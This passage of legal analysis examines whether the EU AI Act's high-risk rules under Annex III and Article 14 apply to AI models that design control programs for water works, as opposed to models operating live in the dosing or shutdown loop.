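On the first reading of the Act, an AI designer falls outside Annex III because the model is neither a component of the water works nor involved in operating it. The program it wrote is a component, but probably not an AI system, because Article 3 defines such a system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a fixed dosing equation does not infer anything. Recital 12 excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons". Code written by a model does not quite fit that exclusion, but being written by a model does not make the program able to infer.

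The argument for the opposite reading is that a faulty shutdown program can make people ill, and it should not matter that the harm comes months after a model writes it. "Management" could also include designing and revising a plant's controllers. This argument is strongest for a product sold specifically to write safety logic for water works, and much weaker for a general chatbot that an engineer happens to use, because Annex III depends on the intended use.

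The first reading fits the wording better, since it is hard to call a tool a component of a plant it never enters. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's note, describes the infrastructure category as a "narrow gateway" with several conditions, all of which a system must meet. Even a system that falls under Annex III may be excluded by Article 6(3) under strict conditions, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. Moving AI from operation to design therefore probably moves it outside the Act's strictest duties. A court could still disagree, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

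The difference between the two placements may also be smaller than it seems. Recital 55, as adopted in 2024, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A water works cannot function properly without chlorine dosing, so a provider could argue that even a live model in the dosing loop is not a safety component. The consequence-based test points the other way. Applied to the water works, the rules give roughly this result:

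| Use of AI | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Live model in the shutdown system | Almost certainly |
| Live model that sets the chlorine dose | Disputed; probably yes if the consequences of failure decide |
| Model sold to write shutdown programs | Probably not, but arguable |
| General-purpose model that an engineer uses to write the dosing program | Very probably not |

If this is right, a utility has a legal reason to prefer mediated control, since it avoids the duties that come with a live model in the shutdown system. But the Act would then impose no high-risk duties at the design stage, where one error can reach all 200 works. The incentive would be reasonable only if the sole danger were a model acting unpredictably while the plant runs.

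If those duties did apply, Article 14 would require providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. For an AI that designs control systems, "in use" would most naturally mean during the design session. An engineer who can reject a draft and close the program already meets the last two conditions. The other three are more demanding, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of dangerous designs that reviewers must catch. The experiments on human approval also suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

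The Act's high-risk duties have also been postponed. The law firm Arthur Cox lists 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for Annex III systems, replacing 2 August 2026, and the amendment that changed it entered into force in July 2026. Until the new deadline, the duties will not apply even to a live model in a shutdown system, so utilities will have to rely on safety standards, sector regulators and their own judgement.
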